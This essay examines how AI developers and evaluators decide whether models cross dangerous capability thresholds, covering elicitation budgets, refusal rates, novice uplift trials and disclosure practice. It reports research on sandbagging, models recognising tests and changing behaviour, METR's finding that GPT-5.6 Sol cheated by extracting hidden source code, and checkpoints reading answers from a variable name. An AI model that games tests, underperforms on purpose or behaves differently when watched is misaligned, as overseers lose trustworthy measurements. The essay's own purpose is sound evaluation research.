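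Models do much better on hacking tests when they have larger token budgets. McFadyen and colleagues tested ten models on a set of 71 hacking puzzles, and all ten were still improving when they reached the cap of 50 million tokens. AISI also reports that no model completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that scores on two simulated attacks rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in computing, with no plateau. McFadyen and colleagues tested later models and found that the newest, Mythos Preview, did level off on The Last Ones, at a high score.

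A fixed token budget can also hide how fast models are improving. According to The Decoder, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models can handle doubled every 67 to 91 days with 2.5 million tokens, and every 40 to 50 days with 50 million. A developer that gives every new model the same small budget may therefore underestimate each one by more than the last.

A larger token budget doesn't always raise a model's score. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model hit its limit of 2.5 million tokens on about 81% of the hacking tasks it failed, but doubling the limit brought almost no improvement. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that larger budgets raised scores on a hacking test but not on a test of defensive security work. Testers therefore have to vary the budget to find out whether a low score would rise. OpenAI did some of this for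 GPT-5.6, publishing curves that show how scores change with the amount of reasoning. A flat curve would be good evidence that more reasoning alone wouldn't help, but HealthBench shows that another method still might raise the score.

### Models that hold back, recognise tests or cheat

A model may also score low because it is underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black et al. (2025) trained some models to do badly on certain tests and asked colleagues to tell them apart from normal models. The colleagues could not do this reliably, and they flagged some normal models as sandbagging. Training on a single correct example of the task restored the sandbagging models' full scores. But it also improved some of the normal models, so a jump in score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

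These cases were artificial because the researchers had trained the models directly to underperform. A model that underperformed without such training might be easier or harder to detect. Also, only people who can train the model can use the remedy, and for a closed model that usually means the developer.

To deliberately underperform only on tests, a model has to be able to tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts from both and asked which were which. Given one random transcript of each kind, the models would rank the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each company's family of closed models, the newest did best. The benchmark measures whether models can recognise a test when asked, but not whether they change their behaviour as a result.

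Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes work by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo in which suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested made it misbehave covertly more often, while adding such reasoning made it misbehave less. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test. The same paper notes that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. Most of this work concerns how models choose to behave, and there is much less evidence that they deliberately hide abilities from their developers (sandbagging). I would therefore treat sandbagging as a smaller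 source of error today than a tight budget or a refusal, though it is much harder to rule out.

Cheating can instead make a score too high. METR (2026) encountered this problem in June when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

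METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. If it counts cheating as success, the estimate is more than 270 hours, well beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks. Excluding the attempts with cheating gives 71 hours, but the interval is 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the most informative long tasks have no data left. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

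A model that cheats on a task may or may not have been able to solve it honestly. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 30. Without cheating, it would have scored between 50 and 70, depending on how many of those 20 tasks it could have solved. Better elicitation might also have led it to solve some of the 30 it failed, so 70 is not an upper bound on its capability. Cheating can also be evidence of a dangerous ability, because a model that finds a hole in its test environment has shown some skill at hacking, even if it has not shown whether it can do the task.

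METR still concluded that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, because other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities both suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That approach is reasonable when the main measurement fails, but it is an inference from what similar models can do.

### A trial with 153 novices

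Thresholds for biology often depend on what people can do with a model's help, so testing the model alone is not enough. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of such help in a real laboratory. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

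The main outcome was whether a participant completed three tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials from an inventory. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and ran without the companies' safety classifiers.

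Four people in the AI group completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters and with AI multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. With so few finishing, they estimated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

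Other results suggest that AI gave a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the internet group, a difference that just missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A statistical model that combined the data from all the tasks estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis makes better use of the data than the main comparison, but the researchers planned it only after seeing the results, so it deserves somewhat less weight.

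OpenAI's High threshold requires "meaningful" help to novices, but OpenAI has set no minimum effect. The trial cannot rule out a doubling of the success rate, though it is good evidence that these models did not give these novices a fivefold increase. A critic who counts a doubling as meaningful could therefore cite the same trial as the company, which could argue that only a fivefold increase is meaningful. One reason to consider a fivefold increase is that, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that an effect that large in a future repeat of the trial would accompany a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

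The result should still have lowered people's estimates of the danger from mid-2025 models. Forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group to finish, and the wide interval is not a good reason to dismiss a surprise of that size. But the trial is weak evidence about later models. A co-author, writing for METR (2026), noted that companies launched four new frontier models during the trial. A team of four spent more than a year on the project, whereas a developer may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

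The trial measured the participants' skill at using AI as well as the models' ability. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failing experiment might have helped the model diagnose it. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate. More experienced users, or people with software built for laboratory work, might do better.

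A second study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), suggests that users were leaving much of the models' ability unused. In the study, 57 novices worked on biology problems that they could solve at a computer. Access to AI multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) and raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Yet the models often did better on their own. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49% alone, while novices with AI scored 25%. The effect of AI access was much larger than in the laboratory trial, probably because laboratory work also requires manual skill and the ability to recognise a contaminated dish, which knowing the right answer doesn't provide.

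### What outsiders can test

Outsiders usually have to test the public product, which may refuse some tasks. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in biology by giving 61 routine tasks, adapted from published research, to 16 combinations of a public model and supporting software. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74%. Most refusals came from filters that providers run separately from the model, so in those cases the test did not measure what the model could do. With GPT-5.5, for example, filters blocked 40% of the routine tasks and the model itself refused only 4%.

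Suppose a model could solve 90% of a set of tasks, but its safeguards block 74% of them at random. An outsider who counts refusals as failures will measure a score of 0.26 × 0.9, or about 23%. Leaving out the refused tasks would correct the score only if the refusals were random. In practice, filters respond to words that sound dangerous, which tasks that test a dangerous ability tend to contain.

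An outsider can sometimes avoid refusals by using neutral wording. Wintermute and colleagues also used 46 tasks that concealed a hazard in the attached data, and most combinations refused these less often than the routine ones. In Zhang and colleagues' study, almost 90% of the participants with AI reported little difficulty getting past the safeguards. However, those models were from 2025, and developers have since added stronger protections. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of its previous models. A more capable model could therefore look weaker to an outsider than its predecessor.

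Some outsiders get better access. For its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received a "railfree" version from OpenAI as well as the final model. Anyone with enough skill and computing power can also download an open-weight model such as gpt-oss and train away its refusals. But an ordinary critic of a closed model can't get a railfree version or train away the model's refusals.

### When strong elicitation overstates the danger

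A serious objection to measuring danger by the best possible score is that a team of experts with no filters, a huge budget and a grader that confirms correct answers may get results that no real criminal could reproduce. McFadyen and colleagues found that letting models submit further answers on Humanity's Last Exam raised their scores by 25 points with feedback on whether each answer was right, but by only 9 points without it. A novice making a pathogen has no such grader and may need weeks to find out whether one step worked.

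I think this objection is right about thresholds that concern a particular kind of user. If A is the kind of person in the threat model, the relevant quantity is

C_A(M) = max over e in E_A of S(M, e),

where E_A contains only the methods that such a person could use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one framework that takes this approach and promises to match its elicitation to the resources of the actors in its threat models. A test of this kind still gives only a lower bound, because the developer won't try everything that such a person might try.

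The objection is much weaker for OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. That threshold includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws without human help, so a user's lack of skill would not limit the model. Hackers also get some of the feedback that novice biologists lack, because they can test an attack on their own copy of the software.

People also find more ways to use a model after its release, as they share prompts and build tools. The laboratory trial's co-author said others could take months to develop tools that make a model more useful. A developer that tests only what today's novices can do may therefore underestimate what novices will later do with the same model.

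If experts spend months getting a dangerous result from a model, the developer can reply that no novice would have managed it. If the accuser recruits real novices and they fail, the developer can cite their failure, even though a failed test is weak evidence that the model lacks the capability. The strongest case would show that people of the kind described in the threshold succeeded with methods available to them at the time. But the developer would first have to specify those people's budget, tools and skills. Even the framework that includes a commitment to match their resources does not specify what those resources are assumed to be.

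## How developers turn mixed evidence into a threshold decision

No test fully settles what a model can do, so someone at the company has to decide. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group works from a Capabilities Report, in which staff compile the model's test scores and any context needed to interpret them. The group may ask outside experts for an opinion but does not have to. Leadership, which OpenAI defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, accepts or rejects the group's recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review leadership's decision and demand reports, and the board itself can reverse the decision.

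The Safety Advisory Group answers to the leadership it advises. Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and picks the chair, who makes the final decisions within the group. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation, and under OpenAI's framework the group cannot "filibuster". This lets the company act quickly in an emergency, but it also means that the group cannot delay a release it is worried about unless leadership or the board agrees.

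### Judgement inside the scores

People's choices affect the results of even the automated tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports two scores for each of four tests for the High threshold in biology. One score is for the answers as the model gave them, and the other counts every refusal as a success, since a model that declines to answer may well know the answer.

| What the test covers | Mark | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
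|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Fixing errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Fixing errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra beat the mark on two of the four tests with its raw answers and on three after the adjustment. OpenAI used the adjusted scores, which is the cautious choice, and treated the model as High. But OpenAI thinks the last two tests in the table may have become too easy to be informative, and is considering retiring them. Without those two, Astra would have passed one test and failed the other.

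The marks for OpenAI's Critical threshold in biology depend even more on opinion. OpenAI used four tests in which a model predicts the results of laboratory experiments, and Astra scored below the mark on all four. OpenAI set the marks for three of the tests partly through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It called these marks preliminary and said setting them was difficult. On a test of how changes to a protein affect its function, where 1 is a perfect score, the mark was 0.60 and Astra's best score was 0.40. If OpenAI had set the mark at 0.35, the same score would have counted as evidence that the model was Critical.

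### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind differ

Anthropic's October 2024 policy gave the final determination to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Version 3, from February 2026, puts less weight on yes-or-no findings about thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. If a new model is "significantly more capable" than earlier ones, Anthropic must discuss how it affects the latest risk report. The company still makes threshold findings, but it can now conclude that risk is low even when it is unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold.

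When a model reaches one of Google DeepMind's alert thresholds, staff prepare a response plan. Under the February 2025 version of the company's framework, corporate bodies such as its AGI Safety Council were responsible for approving these plans. The company sets its alert thresholds below the dangerous level, so people still have to judge whether a model that reaches an alert threshold has also reached the dangerous level.

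### Tests that rule a capability out

Developers have often relied on rule-out tests, which are easier than the dangerous task itself. If a model cannot fix a simple mistake in a laboratory protocol, it probably cannot guide a novice through making a weapon. A model that passes may still be unable to give that guidance, so the developer has to investigate further.

Such a test stops being useful when harmless models start to pass it too. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, that a dangerous model would pass the test 95% of the time, and that a harmless one would pass 20% of the time. If the model fails, the probability that it is dangerous falls to

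(0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 1.5%.

Now suppose that models have improved generally, and harmless ones pass 90% of the time. Almost every model passes, and a pass moves the probability only from 20% to

(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 21%.

Researchers then call the test saturated. Passing it is very weak evidence that a model is dangerous, but the developer can no longer use it to show quickly that a model is safe. The developer can build harder tests, which takes time, or rely on expert opinion. OpenAI did both for Astra. It retired two of the hacking tests it had used for the High threshold because models had saturated them, adopted harder ones, and had its own experts supervise long trials on real software.

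Outside evaluators have the same trouble. When METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June, it chose 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly establish an upper bound on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved, and METR could not establish the bound. METR still thought the model was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results fitted the existing trend and partly because Anthropic had shared a little more evidence. Anthropic's system card accurately described METR's testing as "consistent with" its own conclusion that Mythos 5 remained well below its human engineers in AI research, although the testing had not ruled out the capability.

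### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, Anthropic reported that the model had saturated most of its automated tests of AI research and that its determination rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought that better supporting software could make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

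People who work with a model every day may know its weaknesses better than anyone could from benchmarks alone. But these respondents worked for the company whose model they were judging, and they had to forecast three months of engineering as well as describe the model. The group was also small. If one in ten eligible employees had disagreed, a random sample of 16 would have included none of them about 19% of the time (0.9¹⁶).

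By the summer, Anthropic was applying a threshold based on the speed of progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) sets out the definition from the July 2026 version of the policy. For the threshold to be crossed, Anthropic must observe that its models' capabilities are improving, or expect them to improve, twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the work. The speed-up must also be plausibly due to AI doing research, rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

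This threshold is numerical, yet people still disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed it. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version of the same report, which METR was allowed to read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

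METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also published a broader study, the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), after receiving extensive access to internal data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives its main estimate as roughly twice the rate of progress between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3, and AI research by AI probably accounting for most of the speed-up. On a logarithmic scale, which suits a multiplier, the middle of that interval is

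√(1.3 × 3) ≈ 1.97.

If the uncertainty is roughly symmetric on that scale, the chance that the true figure is above two is close to 50%. On this estimate, a developer that must act unless it can rule out a crossing would have to act, while one that acts only when a crossing is more likely than not could narrowly justify not acting. In August Anthropic reported its best estimate, whereas in biology it had earlier acted because it could not rule out a capability.

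Cotra concludes from METR's study and the policy's wording that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version. She also notes that Anthropic told investors in early November, in the filing for its share offering, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A week later, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 without declaring a crossing. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a review of the model's system card, Mowshowitz objects that readers "are being gaslit" on this point, because METR had just estimated a speed-up of about 1.9.

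Part of the disagreement may come from confusing full automation of AI research with a doubling of its speed. In its own evaluation of Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) considered it unlikely, though uncertain, that the model could fully automate AI research. But a model could double the speed of research long before it could automate all of it, so that finding doesn't help Anthropic much on a threshold about speed. METR had also reached the finding in September, with less information than it had for its later study.

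### Precautionary classification

A developer that cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold can apply the safeguards anyway. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its policy at the time required AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic's *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) describes trials of whether the model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon, attempts by experts to get dangerous help from it, and tests of virology and of evading the screening of DNA orders. Anthropic could not rule out from the results that Opus 4 had the capability, so it released the model with ASL-3 safeguards.

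Adding filters before the evidence is conclusive is safer, because a laboratory trial with novices can take more than a year, and a developer that waited for one might leave a dangerous model unprotected for most of that time. An unnecessary precaution mainly costs money and annoys legitimate users, which is less harmful than releasing a model that could help someone make a weapon.

But a precautionary classification leaves open, perhaps permanently, whether the model crossed the threshold. Once the safeguards are in place, the developer has much less reason to pay for the slow study that would settle whether the model needed them. OpenAI's biology rating for Astra is also precautionary, and the company says that further laboratory studies may change it. Such a classification does help an accuser, because a company that has applied the safeguards can hardly argue that it had no reason to.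 The dispute then moves to whether the safeguards are good enough, and the evidence on that is mostly internal. If the company left out one safeguard, it can still say that it never found that the model crossed the threshold, as OpenAI could in the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Anthropic's higher biology threshold

Anthropic now has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which it explained in the September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

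Anthropic has treated its recent Mythos models as CB-1 and judged that none reached CB-2. In June it called this judgement "much less clear" for Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it made the same judgement about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". The October 2024 policy put the burden of proof on Anthropic, and a "much less clear" judgement probably would not have met it.

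Anthropic heavily restricted its product without finding that the model had crossed the higher threshold. It sells each of these models in two forms, with Mythos reserved for approved users and Fable carrying stronger protections for everyone else. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because it worried that skilled attackers could disguise dangerous work as ordinary research.

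In November Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. Part of the evidence came from an exercise in which teams, including specialists in viruses that infect bacteria, used the model on difficult scientific tasks. In the results Mowshowitz quotes, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Most participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model (13 of 16 in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other). But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

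These results could support either conclusion. The model seems to have compressed about three weeks of work into sixteen hours, or two working days, which suggests that it could replace scarce experts. But the low feasibility scores suggest that the teams still lacked something an expert would have supplied. Anthropic gave more weight to the feasibility scores, which is reasonable because a weapon plan that isn't feasible is of little use, even if it was written quickly.

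Mowshowitz agrees that the model had not crossed CB-2. He describes these assessments as "a function of vibes", in which the numbers rise with each model and Anthropic then decides whether they have risen far enough, though he thinks most of these decisions are good. He mainly complains that Anthropic has not made clear what higher number would have triggered the threshold. He expects some future model to improve suddenly, once somebody finds a way round the failures that hold current models back, and doubts that this method will detect the jump in advance. A series of small increases, each judged acceptable by comparison with the last, could also add up to a crossing that no single assessment identifies.

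### How OpenAI found that Astra was Critical

OpenAI went further with Astra's hacking ability, moving from a precaution to a finding in less than four weeks. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level, based on evaluations over the previous few days and expert assessments. It stopped internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing work on one of its models because of cyber risk.

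OpenAI then tested Astra on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, and it scored 100%. The model may have seen some of the flaws in training, which makes this result weaker evidence. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

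The trials on real software were closer to the wording of the threshold. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code of a widely used browser and standard research tools, but could not offer ideas or steer its research. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack, but the experts noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked the model to adapt its attack to the official version, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. In a separate trial, Astra gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account in less than 12 hours.

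On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold, and released the model two days later. The evidence was strong, but OpenAI still had to interpret it. The first of the threshold's two conditions requires working attacks on "many" hardened critical systems "without human intervention". The published expert trials cover one browser and one operating system, and a strict reader could call the request to switch to the official browser an intervention. Irregular, the outside security company, reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, including attacks on browsers, phones and cloud databases. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of its seven hardest challenges.

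OpenAI had enough flexibility to decide either way on the Critical label. A company that wanted to avoid the label could have made a respectable case from Irregular's results and the word "many". OpenAI instead found that the model met the threshold, which was probably right, since a model that can break into a current browser with so little help is close to what the threshold was meant to catch.

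### The conflict of interest

A developer that declares a crossing has to pay for safeguards and may lose time to its rivals, and its own leaders make the decision. A simple calculation shows when this is most likely to matter. Suppose that safeguards cost $100 million, that a dangerous model without them would cause $10 billion of harm, and that the safeguards would prevent all of it. For society as a whole, they are worth having if the probability p that the model is dangerous satisfies

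p × $10 billion > $100 million,

which means p > 1%. If the company expects to bear only a tenth of the harm itself, through lawsuits and lost business, they are worth having for the company only when p > 10%. Above 10% its interests agree with everyone else's, and below 1% nobody needs the safeguards. The conflict affects the cases in between. (The figures are invented, and a company may of course care about more than its own losses.)

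Developers have rated their own models at levels that brought them added expense and delay, which is evidence against the view that they always choose the convenient answer. OpenAI estimated in August that its new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covered, and said that a significant number of Astra workloads remained paused. OpenAI also halted some training for two weeks after the July intrusion, so not all of the delay came from the threshold decision. Still, the August announcement is better evidence of good faith than the September one. In August OpenAI was less sure of the capability and did not yet have the safeguards it wanted, so the precaution disrupted its work. By September it had strengthened the safeguards, and it announced the finding together with its conclusion that they were good enough for release.

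Ratings that go against a developer's own interests are less useful as evidence of how it handles close calls. By September Astra had broken into a browser and an operating system, and customers with access would soon have discovered that it could, so it would have been hard to keep denying the capability. Outsiders also see only the crossings that companies declare, so they can't distinguish a developer that honestly declared three out of three from one that declared three and talked itself out of a fourth. A conflict of interest could matter in a case like Anthropic's August statement on AI research, because the estimate was just under the threshold and the company's private report admitted that the true figure might be over it. Nothing public shows that self-interest affected the wording, and Anthropic did let METR read the private version.

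## What developers publish and what they withhold

METR could see how close Anthropic's August estimate was to the threshold for AI research because Anthropic let it read the private version of the report. Most outsiders have only the published system card. The table lists seven things they would need in order to check a threshold determination, and what two developers provided in recent cards.

| What an outsider needs | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.2 |
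|---|---|---|
| Test tasks | A description of each test, usually with the number of questions; some hacking tests are public | A description of exercises in which teams used the model on difficult scientific tasks |
| Elicitation methods | Tools and computing for several tests, and a general statement for the rest | The make-up of the teams and the hours of work |
| Raw scores | Biology scores with and without an adjustment for refusals, but no answers to individual questions | Graders' average estimates and tallies of participants' answers |
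| Pass mark and its date | Marks for the biology tests and how OpenAI chose them, but no dates | No clear figure that would have crossed the higher biology threshold |
| Expert opinions | The number of experts surveyed, but not what each one said | Graders' estimates in summary |
| Disagreement | The Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, but no vote or minority view | METR's view of the model's research ability, in text that Anthropic could edit |
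| Version tested | Separate results for some earlier checkpoints and for versions trained not to refuse | A note that METR tested an early snapshot |

A developer that sets the pass mark after seeing the scores can always put it just above them, so it matters when the mark was set. OpenAI says it was already working on new tests for Critical biological capability before it began testing Astra, but it does not say whether it had fixed the new marks by then. A developer could show that it fixed its marks before testing, without revealing anything dangerous, by first publishing a cryptographic hash of the file containing its tests and marks. A hash is a short code that nobody could later match to a different file. An auditor who saw the file afterwards could use the hash to confirm that the company had not changed it.

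### What readers can check for themselves

OpenAI published enough about Astra's biology tests for outsiders to check part of its reasoning. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63.3%, or 90.0% if every refusal counts as a success, and the mark was 80%. A sceptic might say that Astra passed only because OpenAI gave it credit for questions it didn't answer. But the two scores show that Astra refused about 26.7% of the questions, so its score on the questions it did answer was

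63.3 / (100 − 26.7) ≈ 86%.

Astra therefore also passes under this calculation, unless the questions it refused were much harder than the rest. The calculation doesn't change the results of the other three High tests.

Published details can also show that a test is bad. In a test that OpenAI has retired, models had to find the one protein in a set of five that binds to a target, but they weren't told there was only one. Picking one at random would presumably be right about 20% of the time. Astra scored 0.0%, and so did a version trained not to refuse. This probably reflects how the models answered, perhaps by naming several proteins or none, more than what they know about biology. OpenAI also disclosed that some interim checkpoints had worked out the number of correct answers from a variable whose name included "single_true". A reader who knew only that Astra was below the 30% mark would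 have missed both problems.

Outsiders can check less about AI self-improvement. Astra scored 78.05% on a set of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own research, which corresponds to fixing 32. OpenAI says this was below its mark for High, but doesn't state the mark in the accompanying text. With so few bugs, the 95% confidence interval for Astra's success rate runs from about 63% to 88%. The score is therefore fairly clear evidence that Astra falls below a mark of 95%, but only weak evidence that it falls below a mark of 80%.

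Anthropic's *System card* for Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, opens with a summary that argues mainly by comparison with an earlier model, Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 "differed only modestly" from Mythos 5.1 in biology and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept the earlier model below CB-2, Anthropic's higher biology threshold. This reasoning is sensible if the judgement about Mythos 5.1 was right, but Anthropic had made that judgement "with some uncertainty" three weeks before, so an outsider has to check both determinations.

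A developer can also publish a number without the information that would make it useful. Anthropic reported that in 43% of the transcripts from its automated behaviour audits, Mythos 5.2 recognised that it was in a test and let this affect a substantive choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company offers "little to no estimation" of how this recognition changes the model's behaviour. The objection is fair, because the audits make the model look safer than it is if it becomes more careful when it suspects a test, and more dangerous than it is if it becomes more reckless because it thinks nothing is real. The audits examine how the model chooses to behave, so they matter more for claims about its alignment than for claims about its capabilities.

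Developers also revise their cards after release. OpenAI changed Astra's card on three dates in September. Six days after releasing the model, it added that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings". On 22 September it corrected Astra's results on a health test because it had set up the test incorrectly. OpenAI lists these changes at the top of the card, which is good practice, but anyone who wants to show what the company knew at release needs a copy from that day. Scores from different cards also may not be comparable. OpenAI changed how it scores ExploitBench after publishing the GPT-5.6 card, and says the change slightly raises scores overall.

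### Reasons for keeping evidence back

The best reason to withhold evidence is that it could help someone do harm. OpenAI analysed its safeguards against biological weapons with three detailed scenarios, each involving a different pathogen and attacker. It keeps the scenarios private but showed them to selected outside experts for feedback. That is a good solution, but only the scenarios and the model's dangerous answers need it. Developers can publish pass marks and the number of attempts a tester allowed, because these would not help anyone make a weapon.

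Security is also a sound reason to withhold details, though often a temporary one. OpenAI hasn't named the browser and the operating system that Astra broke into, because some users may still be running unpatched versions. It also withholds details of the software in Sandbox Bench, an internal set of 22 hacking challenges, all but one of which involve previously unknown flaws. (Astra solved 10 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved one.) Once software makers have fixed the flaws and users have installed the updates, OpenAI could publish much more. Details of how a company detects misuse stay sensitive for longer, since attackers could use them to avoid detection. For this reason, OpenAI publishes only a summary of its Safeguards Report. But it gave four private security companies an interface that showed which layer of its safeguards had blocked an attempt, so they could look for weak points more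 systematically than ordinary users can.

Developers also keep tests secret so that future models can't learn the answers, as Astra may have done with ExploitBench. But fewer people can find mistakes in a secret test. When OpenAI used SEC-bench Pro, a public test of finding software flaws, it noticed that the official grading program was inaccurate and told the maintainer. An outsider could not have done the same for OpenAI's proprietary protein test. A trusted third party can solve most of this problem by inspecting the questions without publishing them, or by writing its own test and keeping it secret. Once a developer retires a test, contamination is no longer much of a reason to keep it secret, although some questions may still be hazardous to publish.

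OpenAI has good reason to treat the tasks in some of its tests as trade secrets. Its debugging test is made from failures in its own experiments, and another test requires models to write fast code for hardware that OpenAI designed. Rivals could learn a lot from either set of tasks, but they would probably gain much less from knowing the mark on the debugging test. An evaluator bound by confidentiality could examine the tasks and report whether they are hard enough to support OpenAI's conclusion.

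Legal exposure is the weakest reason for withholding information. A company that records that its model crossed a threshold without the required safeguards creates evidence against itself, so its lawyers may want it to write and publish as little as possible. But this concern is strongest when a breach has happened, which is when outsiders most need the evidence. Disclosing to a third party also helps less with this concern than with the others, because a court might be able to demand the third party's records too.

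When developers disclose evidence confidentially, the public has to trust the evaluator instead of checking the evidence. That can be reasonable if the evaluator is competent, saw enough and was free to disagree. Developers could make this trust easier by saying which items they withheld, why, and who had seen them.

### Models that only the company uses

A developer normally publishes a system card when it releases a model, so a model that stays inside the company may never have one. A card may also appear after the safeguards were due. OpenAI published Astra's card almost four weeks after concluding that the model might be Critical, the level at which OpenAI's duties begin during development.

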